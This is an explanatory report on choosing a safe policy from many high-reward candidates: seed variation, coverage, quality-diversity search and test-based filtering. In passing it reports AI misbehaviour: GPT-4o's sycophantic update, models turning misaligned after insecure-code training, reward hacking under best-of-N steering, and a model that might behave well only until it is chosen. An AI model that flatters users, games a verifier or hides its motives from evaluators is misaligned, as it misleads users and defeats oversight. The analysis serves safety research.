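# Choosing a safe policy from a large pool of high-reward candidates

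## Searching for many policies first and choosing among them afterwards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. A robot's policy maps camera images to arm movements, and a chatbot's policy maps a prompt to a reply. Developers train a policy by running it, giving each result a numerical reward, and adjusting the policy to earn more. Training normally produces one policy, and the developer hopes that a policy with a high reward is also safe. Another approach is to search widely for many different high-reward policies, then choose among them for safety.

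The procedure has three stages:

1. Generate candidates. The developer trains many policies, or draws many outputs from a single policy. These form the candidate pool, and N stands for the number of candidates in it.
2. Keep the candidates with high training reward. This removes the ones that cannot do the job.
3. Select for safety. A person or an automated test examines the remaining candidates and chooses one.

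The third stage requires information that the reward doesn't provide. A developer who chose the remaining policy with the highest reward would only be continuing the second stage, and would learn nothing new about safety.

### Why not put safety into the reward?

A reward is an incomplete description of what its designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for that and checks it on terrain made of dirt and grass. Later the robot meets lava, which she never thought of, and drives through it. Because the training terrain had no lava, a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignored it, and more training could not have separated a robot that avoids lava from one that does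 not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a written reward is only evidence about the designer's real aim.

Policies with equal reward can differ in safety. Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compares training to hiring. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose a chief executive based on a work trial. Honest applicants, flatterers and applicants with their own plans for the money can all do well in the trial, and the child sees only their performance. Training searches a large space of possible models for one that performs well, and models with different motives may perform equally well.

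Machine-learning researchers call a milder version of this problem underspecification. The training setup does not determine which of several equally accurate models it produces. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses stress tests to expose the differences between such models. A stress test runs a model on specially designed inputs, for example to check whether it works equally well for different subgroups or still works when the data change in a particular way. Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data, so they reveal much less about how the models differ.

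Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) measured this in large language models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained twelve open models on computer code with security holes, because earlier work had found that such training can make a model express harmful aims on unrelated subjects. They saved copies of each model during training and gave them 240 unfinished sentences to complete, and a second AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned the whole coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no statistically significant loss of alignment compared with a copy trained on secure code. By the end of training, it scored 4.42 points below that copy. Someone choosing between steps 8 and 40 by coding skill alone would have had no reason to prefer step 8.

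That result gives the procedure only limited support. Only two of the twelve models consistently became misaligned, the "skill" was itself undesirable, and the candidates were a narrow pool of successive snapshots from one training run. Still, equally skilled candidates differed greatly in safety, and a separate test could tell them apart.

### Is judging easier than specifying?

The other reason to choose afterwards is that judging a finished candidate may be easier than describing a good one in advance. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. Chatbot training depends on a similar assumption. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that qualities such as politeness or harmlessness are hard to capture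 in a single correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

However, Leike and colleagues also note that checking a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, though checking becomes easier again if the answer comes with an explanation the judge can follow.

Safety adds a difficulty because it depends on what a policy would do in situations that may almost never arise. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) describes a toy world in which the starting point leads at random to one of M branches. Every action earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. The pool contains M policies, and each behaves unusually only on its own branch. An auditor may look up a policy's action in n situations and must then identify the policy. The auditor succeeds with probability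 at most (n + 1)/M, which is about 10% with 1,000 branches and 100 look-ups.

Shihab and colleagues designed this world to be difficult, but they state that a large pool alone doesn't make auditing hard. An auditor can manage even an enormous pool if each look-up reveals a lot about the policy. Auditing is hard when a policy looks normal almost everywhere. So the assumption that judging is easier seems reasonable for faults that show up in ordinary use, but much weaker for faults that appear only under rare conditions.

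### True value, proxy score and selector

A candidate's true value is how good and safe it really is. Nobody can observe this directly when choosing, so the choice has to be based on a proxy score, which is a measurable estimate of true value. The selector is whatever makes the choice: a person, a test suite, a simulator, or a reward model (a neural network trained to predict human judgments).

OpenAI says that deciding whether a response is helpful or factually accurate takes careful human checking, so it trains a reward model on human preferences and uses the model's predictions as a proxy for human judgments. A few fields have perfect checkers. In mathematics, for instance, a program called a proof assistant can certify that a proof is correct. But according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), such checkers are rare, and most of the available ones are finite test suites or learned reward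 models, either of which a wrong answer can pass.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behavior and finds that a high score is less informative about the task when verdicts are easier to obtain and more frequent. Human judgment comes closest to what people want, but it is slow and expensive. A robot policy's confidence in its own actions takes almost no effort to measure, but it relates only indirectly to whether the robot is doing well.

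Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In policy selection, the harder a developer pushes for a high proxy score, the less reliable that score may become as a measure of true value.

### Filters and rankings

Selectors work in two basic ways. A filter accepts or rejects each candidate separately against a fixed standard, while a ranking compares the candidates and takes the one with the highest proxy score.

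A filter tests each candidate separately, so an unsafe candidate has the same chance of passing whether the pool holds ten candidates or ten thousand. A ranking selects the candidate with the highest score. That score rises as the pool grows, and part of the rise may be measurement error in the candidate's favor (the winner's curse).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, precisely distinguishes filtering from ranking in systems that produce many answers and submit one. If the system accepts at least one answer and picks at random among those it accepts, its accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If it takes the top-scoring answer from a very large pool, its accuracy depends on the share of answers with extremely high scores that are correct. Either share can be larger, depending on how often wrong answers get very high scores, so ranking can be less accurate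 than filtering.

Many systems combine a learned ranking with a fixed rule. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot controller that uses a learned model to rank 8 or 16 possible movements and a fixed rule to reject any that violate the robot's physical limits or its geometric model of obstacles. The learned model can reorder the movements that pass the rule but cannot readmit any that fail. The rule relies on its own model of the robot and its surroundings, so it would miss an obstacle that the sensors don't detect.

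### Models, action plans and responses

Developers and researchers use the procedure at three levels.

The largest kind of candidate is a whole trained model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed models before release at the time, using automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations that could block a launch, and a trial with a small number of users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, went through this review. The evaluations generally looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. The company later called the launch the wrong decision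 and wrote that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed.

On a robot, the candidate is usually the next short plan of action. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a cycle in which the policy samples N short action sequences, a verifier scores each one, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, study this cycle in simulation with up to 75 candidates at a time. Their verifier predicts what each plan would do over five control steps and combines a safety score with a score for progress on the task. To imitate an imperfect verifier, they add errors to its predictions, for example by shifting the predicted positions of objects by around ten centimeters. They then rescore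 the chosen plan with the accurate simulator. This gives them a close estimate of the plan's true value over those five steps, which a robot outside the laboratory would not have.

A candidate can be as small as a single response from a language model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI used it with WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. Taking the best of 64 answers worked better than training the model further by reinforcement learning, possibly in part because the model could visit many more websites in 64 attempts.

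At the two smaller levels, the first two stages of the procedure largely merge, because a single policy already trained for high reward supplies the entire pool.

Evidence from one level does not automatically apply to another. Some of the mathematics is common to all three, since the highest of N noisy scores behaves in much the same way whatever the scores describe. But a developer can draw 64 responses in seconds, whereas 64 large models would be very expensive to train and would probably share data and methods, and therefore faults. The selector can also read a response in full before choosing it, but can observe a trained model in only a small sample of situations, and the model goes on acting after the choice. A model can therefore behave well only until it is chosen, like the job applicant in Cotra's comparison, while a finished piece of text cannot. Experiments with responses and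 robot plans are plentiful because they are cheap, but using them to draw conclusions about whole models requires a reason to think that these differences do not matter.

### Three questions

The procedure's success depends on whether the pool contains a safe candidate, whether the selector can find it, and whether selecting changes what the search produces.

The first two are separate requirements, and Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a good candidate exists multiplied by the probability that the selector picks it if it does. Zhong and colleagues divide their robot controller in the same way, with one component responsible for proposing at least one good movement and another for identifying it. A larger pool helps with the first requirement but may not help with the second. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that more samples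 can make a useful action more likely to appear "without making it any easier to recognize." Iyengar reports that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, repeated attempts by a small language model eventually included a correct answer for 98% of the problems, while the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stayed near 43%.

That product is valid only if the source of candidates stays the same while the selector works, and the third question is whether it does. Suppose a developer discards each model that fails a safety test and ignores the result when training the next one. The test then has no influence on what training produces. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training reward, training pushes directly toward models that pass, and an unsafe model might need only a small change to pass while remaining unsafe. The Alignment Forum post *Validating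 against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that these two uses of the same test differ in kind. Ordinary practice falls between them, since developers usually look at the last round of scores before deciding what to try next.

### A running example

The same post gives an example with round numbers that makes the three questions easier to work with. In it, a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI model, most of them bad, and a fairly good safety test that each finished model either passes or fails.

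- 10% of the candidates are safe. This is the base rate, the share of safe candidates before any selection.
- 90% of the safe candidates pass the test.
- 10% of the unsafe candidates also pass. This is the false-pass rate.

The numbers are invented, and the post concedes that real safety tests may be worse than this one and safe models rarer.

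## Where a diverse pool comes from: repeated training, sampling and quality-diversity search

In the running example, one candidate in ten is safe. Choosing among candidates is worthwhile only if they differ in safety, but a developer who trains the same model a hundred times could end up with a hundred near-copies of one policy, all safe or all unsafe. The three main ways to get a varied pool are to repeat the training with different random choices, sample many times from one trained model, or run a search that deliberately collects different kinds of behavior.

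### Why equally rewarded policies differ

Underspecification arises because a neural network has very many adjustable values, called parameters, and many different settings of them usually give a low loss, meaning little error on the training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape AI systems, points out that some of these settings may solve the problem in qualitatively different ways.

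The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin always lay in the same place during training, so going to the coin and going to that place earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Chance partly determines which solution a training run reaches. Training typically starts with some random parameters and processes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so changing it is the simplest way to get another candidate from the same training recipe.

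The best-known demonstration of this is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). It fine-tuned BERT, an old language model, 100 separate times, each time training it further to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial parameters of a small classifier on top of BERT.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on questions of the same kind as the training data. McCoy and colleagues then gave them a harder test called HANS, which detects reliance on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it reuses that sentence's words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such questions ranged from 0% to 66%, and scores on the ordinary test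 were almost useless for predicting which models would do well.

The models' results were reasonably consistent on five of the six main HANS categories. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that later researchers found that the models that handled word overlap well and the ones that failed lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The 100 runs had apparently settled on distinct solutions rather than scattering around a single one.

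### Does safety vary between seeds?

A grammatical shortcut in BERT is very different from the safety of a current model. More recent experiments are more relevant to current models' safety, but their results are mixed.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. They sent each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, changing the seed changed one model's score from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of such a gap can come from the measurement, because the models' wording is partly random, and repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores.

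Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on insecure code with two seeds. Two models consistently became misaligned, and three more showed a statistically significant effect with only one seed. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, lost 2.06 points on the ten-point alignment scale with one seed and 0.99 with the other. This is limited evidence that the seed matters, because both seeds moved the score in the same direction in all three models, and a significant result beside a non-significant one does not establish that the two runs differ. The seed also changed how early the problem appeared. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe copy came at step 24 with one seed, after the model had learned 97% of the coding skill, and at step 12 with the other, after it had learned 75%.

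*Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's actions depend on its written reasoning, which matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to predict the actions. Three training runs with the same accuracy reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on this measure. The variation between these runs was larger than the difference in scores between the accuracy reward and a reward designed to make the reasoning more faithful.

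*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that runs with different learning schedules reached similar levels of misalignment. The largest difference in score shrank as the number of test samples grew, so some of the apparent variety came from testing with few samples.

Depending on the model, differences in test scores between training runs can be mostly noise or mostly real differences in accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. With the smaller model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80% between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21%. The 15% of runs that did best on one set of questions were just 0.09% better than average on another. With the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24% and 2.08%, so nearly all the variation was real.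 A developer can check this by testing the whole pool on two separate sets of questions. If different candidates score best on each set, the differences in their true accuracy are small.

Responses sampled from one model also vary in safety. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a model may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on the next. The average rate of such flips was 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least random word choice, and 19.4% at temperature 1. A pool of responses to a borderline request can therefore contain both refusals and harmful answers.

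### How large must the pool be?

Let p be the base rate, so that each candidate has a probability of 1 − p of being unsafe. If the candidates are independent, the probability that all N of them are unsafe is (1 − p)^N. The probability that the pool contains at least one safe candidate, called its coverage, is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Pool size N | Coverage when p = 10% | Coverage when p = 0.1% |
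|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

A developer who wants a 95% chance of having at least one safe candidate needs 29 candidates when p is 10%, and 2,995 when p is 0.1%. For small p the number is roughly 3/p. Sampling thousands of responses is practical for an important question, but training thousands of large models is not. If safe models are that rare, changing the training recipe to raise p will usually help more than adding candidates.

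The developer also doesn't know p in advance. A hundred unsafe candidates in a row would be very surprising if p were 10%, but normal if it were 0.1%.

### Correlated candidates

The formula assumes that candidates are independent, but candidates that share a starting model, data and training method are not. Suppose a training recipe has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, 20% of its models are safe, and if it isn't, none are. Any one model then has a 10% chance of being safe. Ten models from this recipe have only a 45% chance of including a safe one, compared with 65% for ten independent candidates that each have the same 10% chance. Training more models from the recipe can't raise that chance above 50%.

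The effective pool size is the number of independent candidates that would give the same coverage. In this invented example, ten models have an effective pool size between five and six, and a million models have one below seven. Ten recipes, each with an independent chance of being sound, would give the full 65% coverage.

The BERT experiment contains clear signs of such correlation. If each model had made mistakes at random on 16% of the ordinary questions, any two models would have given the same answer to at most about 73% of them. The actual figure was 93.1%. All 100 models got the same 526 of the 9,815 questions wrong, so on those questions even a perfect selector would have had no correct candidate to pick. (McCoy and colleagues note that some of the official answers are themselves doubtful.)

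Misaligned models can also share internal features. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words, by their contribution to misaligned behavior in several separately fine-tuned models. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model. Restoring the original model's contribution at the top five heads reduced misaligned answers more than doing the same at randomly chosen heads. This suggests that the shared starting model, which a new seed doesn't change, partly determines how a fault develops.

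Mixing models from different companies may add less diversity than expected. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may lack true diversity if their training overlaps.

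Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the comparison was too easy, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format and so look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains after this correction.

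Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. To summarize the variety they used the effective number of ideas:

exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of idea i. The result is k if k ideas are equally common, and it falls as one idea comes to dominate. It was 6.2 for all responses and 1.86 for the 617 that offered a single metaphor. Time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so the result would probably be higher for other subjects.

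Those 617 responses contained eleven different comparisons, but the effective number was only 1.86 because most of them were rare. Coverage depends on rare candidates as well as common ones, so a pool dominated by one idea may still include the candidate that the selector needs, although drawing a rare candidate takes many more samples.

An easy remedy is to vary the prompt, which reliably increased diversity in the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, but it doesn't suit every model. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) compared two models that write computer-checked mathematical proofs, giving each 16 attempts per problem. The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote nearly the same proof every time it saw the same prompt, and varying the prompt helped it solve more problems. The other model, which had learned from example proofs, already produced varied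 attempts, and varying the prompt made it solve fewer problems.

### Searching for variety with MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search makes variety an explicit goal. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the most widely used algorithm of this kind.

The developer first chooses a performance score and a few behavior descriptors, which are measurable features that should vary across the pool. For a robot design, performance might be speed and the descriptors might be height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into intervals produces a grid of cells, such as one for tall, light robots. The algorithm then works as follows:

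1. Generate some random candidates, test each one, and put it in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the best performance.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its occupant.
3. Mutate the copy, which means changing it slightly at random.
4. Test the mutated copy to measure its performance and descriptors.
5. If the matching cell is empty, put the copy there. If the cell is occupied, replace the occupant only if the copy performs better.
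6. Return to step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

The search produces an archive of the best candidate found for each cell. A tall, light robot competes only with other tall, light robots, so it can stay in the archive even if a short, heavy one is much faster. A mutated candidate often belongs in a different cell from its parent, so progress on one kind of behavior can help with another. Some cells stay empty, either because no such candidate can exist or because the search never finds one.

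*EliteReplay* (2026) tested whether MAP-Elites produces more variety than ordinary sampling, using a language model that solves programming questions. Each method had 72,000 attempts at the same 1,000 questions. The first samples filled 1,132 cells of the MAP-Elites archive, and eight rounds of mutation raised this to 2,708. On the 547 questions for which both methods had at least two solutions, two solutions from the archive used different strategies 66.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% for ordinary sampling. Because the budgets were equal, this is good evidence that directed search adds variety. But *EliteReplay* measured strategy by program structure, and two programs with different structures can have the same security hole.

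### Choosing from an archive after damage

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) shows that an archive can contain a solution to a problem that arises only later. The experiments used a six-legged walking robot with 18 motors and 36 adjustable values that control its gait. The performance score was walking speed, and the six descriptors were the share of time that each leg touched the ground.

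MAP-Elites tried 40 million gaits in simulation, which took about two weeks on one computer, and produced an archive of roughly 13,000. Cully and colleagues then tested the real robot in six conditions: undamaged, with a leg shortened, with a leg unpowered, with one leg missing, with two legs missing, and with a makeshift repair. They made five attempts in each condition with each of eight separately built archives, for a total of 240 experiments.

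The robot did not know what was broken. It used each gait's simulated speed as an initial prediction, with low confidence. It then chose a promising gait, tried it for real, and measured its speed with an on-board camera. If the gait was slower than predicted, the robot lowered its predictions for similar gaits as well. For instance, when a gait that relied on the missing leg failed, the predicted speeds of other gaits that relied on that leg also fell. The robot stopped once a gait it had tried reached at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait in the archive.

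A standard hand-designed gait moved the damaged robot at 0.03 to 0.05 meters per second. The gaits from the archive reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 meters per second, and the robot typically found one in about a minute, after eight trials. When Cully and colleagues removed the archive and searched the 36 values directly with a similar statistical method, they found no working gait.

The archive did not need many good gaits for each kind of damage. *AutoQD* (2025) makes the same point about policies for simulated robots whose mass changes after training. Most of the policies do badly, but the archive is useful if a few do much better than the rest. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that plan long tasks. When an agent stops making progress, it returns to an earlier point and switches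 to an archived planning policy that behaves differently.

These results support selection from an archive under favorable conditions. The robot could measure its walking speed, which was what mattered, within seconds, and a failed trial did little harm. Many safety problems meet neither condition, so a developer can't deploy eight models in turn to find out which one causes an accident.

### How noise fills an archive with lucky candidates

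MAP-Elites tests each candidate only once, but on a real robot, or in a simulator with random starting positions, a second test may give a different result. Suppose 200 gaits of equal quality land in the same cell during a search. Each score contains some random error, so the cell keeps the gait whose error raised its score the most, along with the inflated score. Since MAP-Elites never retests an occupant, only a candidate with an even higher score can replace it. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs in every cell before the final selection from the archive.

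Errors also affect the descriptors, so a candidate may land in a cell where it does not belong. Erratic candidates have an advantage because their results are scattered over many cells, giving them more chances to take one. This could be serious if a descriptor is related to safety. For example, one cell might be for delivery robots that never come within a meter of a person. If few policies behave that way, the cell may go to an erratic one that met nobody near its path during its only test.

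Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the damage on four simulated tasks: a robot arm and robots with two, four and six legs. They ran each algorithm ten times at each of up to four computing budgets, then retested every stored solution 512 times and built a corrected archive from the median results. On the two-legged walker, the corrected archive from MAP-Elites was worse than the one from a version that only generated random solutions. MAP-Elites had repeatedly mutated good solutions, producing many similar ones until some received lucky evaluations.

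Testing every new candidate several times and averaging the results worked less well than Flageat and Cully expected, and with the smallest budget it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. They suggest that this method rejects early solutions that are still unreliable but could have led to better ones.

Two other approaches worked better. Deep-Grid keeps several solutions in each cell and lets a new solution replace any of them regardless of score, so a lucky score can't keep a solution in the archive permanently. It was the best method on three of the four tasks. Archive-sampling retests the whole archive in every round, averages the new results with the old ones, and moves any solution whose updated average places it in a different cell. Archive-sampling and a variant that also tests new solutions more often were clearly the best methods on the four-legged robot, the hardest task.

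*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARIA, a method that repairs an archive after the search has finished. ARIA retests each solution to find the cell where it lands on average, then creates thousands of slightly different versions and ranks them. Versions that land in that cell rank above those that miss it, and those that land in it are ranked by performance. ARIA shifts the solution toward the better versions and repeats the process 75 or 100 times. Finally, it fills each empty cell in the same way, starting from a solution in a neighboring cell.

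The table below compares ARIA with plain MAP-Elites and with a version that tests every solution 32 times. All scores come from retesting the finished archives, which had 1,024 cells each. The quality score is the sum of the solutions' average performances, each scaled from 0 to 1. The reliability score is the sum of the solutions' probabilities of landing in their own cells.

| Task and score | MAP-Elites | 32 tests per solution | ARIA, starting from MAP-Elites |
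|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, quality | 506 | 534 | 722 |
| Arm, reliability | 319 | 254 | 653 |
| Four-legged robot, quality | 118 | 307 | 766 |
| Four-legged robot, reliability | 13 | 33 | 454 |
| Two-legged walker, quality | 67 | 169 | 81 |
| Two-legged walker, reliability | 20 | 124 | 562 |

ARIA also increased the number of filled cells by at least 50% on every task. The walker results show that improving reliability can lower performance, although ARIA reached a quality score of 248 on that task when it started from a single well-trained solution. The method used up to 430 million evaluations, which is possible in a fast simulator but not with real robots or human judges. It also aims only for consistent descriptors, so a repaired solution's performance may still vary between tests.

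A developer who cannot do any of this can at least discard the stored scores and retest the finished archive before choosing from it. Retesting corrects the exaggerated scores, but it cannot recover better candidates that were replaced during the search by ones with lucky scores.

### Does the variety include safety?

Even a perfectly measured archive varies only in the ways its descriptors capture. Mouret and Clune describe its members as diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space", meaning the descriptors the developer chose. In *Quality Diversity for Robot Learning*, Batra and Nikolaidis (2024) criticize the field because many methods produce archives in which each policy simply moves to a different position. They show that a single policy that accepts a destination, combined with a standard route planner, can do the same job. A thousand such policies may all have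 the same skill and share its faults.

The rule for replacing an occupant can make this worse. Suppose a delivery robot saves time by passing close to people, and the descriptors record only its destination. The careless version of each route is slightly faster, so it replaces the careful version in every cell. The finished archive then covers every destination but contains no careful policy. A larger grid would not help, because p is also zero in each new cell.

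Descriptors don't always have to match the later problem exactly. Cully and colleagues repeated their damage experiments in simulation with six descriptors chosen at random from a list of 63, and the results were much the same. But those experiments involved only walking, and how a robot moves its body affects how well it walks with a broken leg. We have no similar reason to expect variety in gait to produce variety in, say, how a robot treats private information.

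People can help define which kinds of variety matter. In *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), people answer questions about examples of behavior, and the system learns descriptors from their answers for use in MAP-Elites. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) reports that descriptors learned this way beat ones found without human help and compare well with ones designed by hand. People can also choose between policies directly. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), researchers trained four robot navigation policies with an extra reward for behaving differently from one another. Participants then watched two policies travel between the same start and goal, either in virtual reality or on video, and said which they preferred. Keeping the start and goal the same made it easier to attribute a preference to the robot's behavior.

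However, people can only point out differences they see. If a policy misbehaves only in a rare situation, it looks normal in the examples and ends up in the same cell as a safe one. Automatic descriptors have the same weakness when they are computed from ordinary test runs.

With repeated training, developers don't have to name the important difference in advance. The 100 BERT models varied in how they handled swapped subjects and objects, without being designed to, because the training data left the matter open. But the developer can't control what varies, and a fault that comes from the shared data or starting model may appear in every run. Using different data, starting models and training methods makes such faults less likely to affect the whole pool.

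A developer could also make a safety measurement one of the descriptors, so that the search tries to fill cells at every level of safety. Careful delivery robots would then no longer compete with careless ones. But the search would place and keep candidates partly because of their results on that measurement, including lucky ones, so the final selector would need a different safety test.

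## Accepting the first candidate that passes a safety test

The simplest way to find a safe candidate in a mixed pool is to test candidates one at a time and keep the first that passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the chance that this candidate is safe.

Of 1,000 candidates in the running example, 100 are safe, and 90 of those pass the test. The other 900 are unsafe, and 90 of them also pass. Half of the 180 candidates that pass are therefore safe, so passing raises the chance that a candidate is safe from 10% to 50%. Since 18% of candidates pass, the developer needs to test about 5.6 on average to find one that passes.

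Odds are easier to use here than percentages. The odds of safety are the ratio of safe to unsafe candidates. A pass multiplies these odds by t/f, where t is the share of safe candidates that pass and f is the false-pass rate. In the example, t/f is 9, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1. Passing a second test with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 9 again if its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

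| Independent tests passed | Chance that the candidate is safe | Average number of candidates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 90% | 11.1 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 13.6 |

The third test adds only about 2.4 candidates to the total, because nine in ten of the candidates that reach it are safe and most of those pass.

### Why earlier rejections make no difference

Under the assumptions of the example, a candidate that passes after forty others have been rejected is exactly as likely to be safe as one that passes on the first try, so the earlier rejections are not evidence that it passed by luck.

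Let a be the probability that a candidate is both safe and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. In the example, a is 9% and s is 18%. For candidate k to be the first to pass, the k − 1 candidates before it must all fail, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). Then:

P(safe | candidate k is the first to pass) = (1 − s)^(k−1) · a / [(1 − s)^(k−1) · s] = a/s

The rejections multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so they cancel out. This holds only if the draws are independent, the source doesn't change, and the pass mark stays fixed. If an impatient developer lowers the pass mark, f rises for later candidates.

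If the developer tests at most N candidates, the chance of accepting a safe one is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). Iyengar derives this formula for language models, but it applies to any filter of this kind. With ten candidates, the developer has a 43% chance of accepting a safe candidate, a 43% chance of accepting an unsafe one, and a 14% chance of accepting none. Raising N reduces only the chance of accepting none, and the chance of accepting a safe candidate can never exceed a/s, which is 50% here. Picking at random among all the candidates that pass gives the same result as taking the first. Picking the one with the highest reward would add a ranking, which has its own errors.

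### Strict tests need more candidates

Lowering the false-pass rate helps far more than accepting more of the safe candidates. If the test in the example accepted every safe candidate, a candidate that passed would have a 53% chance of being safe, up from 50%. If the test instead accepted only 1% of the unsafe candidates, that chance would be 91%.

A stricter pass mark usually rejects more safe candidates as well as more unsafe ones. Suppose it cuts the pass rate for safe candidates, t, from 90% to 45% and the pass rate for unsafe candidates, f, from 10% to 1%. A candidate that passes then has an 83% chance of being safe, but the developer must test 18.5 candidates on average to find one that passes. The added safety justifies producing that many candidates if they are responses, but not if they are large trained models.

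Filtering can do harm when there are too few candidates. Iyengar examined an AI agent that repaired faults in real software, with a second model estimating whether each repair was correct. When the agent made only one attempt, rejecting repairs rated below 50% reduced the share of faults it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected repairs were correct and there was no other attempt to replace them. A planner fitted to part of the data chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more. That comparison treated a wrong repair as no worse than no repair. Filtering a single candidate may still make sense when an unsafe policy is worse than none.

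Developers also need to know their test's error rates, and the errors they notice may not be the ones that matter most. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that an audit of an automated test suite for AI coding agents found 28 defects. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and only two admitted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. If a test wrongly rejects a candidate, the developer has to try another, but the search ends as soon as the test wrongly accepts one.

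### Two tests with the same blind spot

The 90% figure for two tests depends on the tests being independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example for safety techniques in general. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is no safer than using one.

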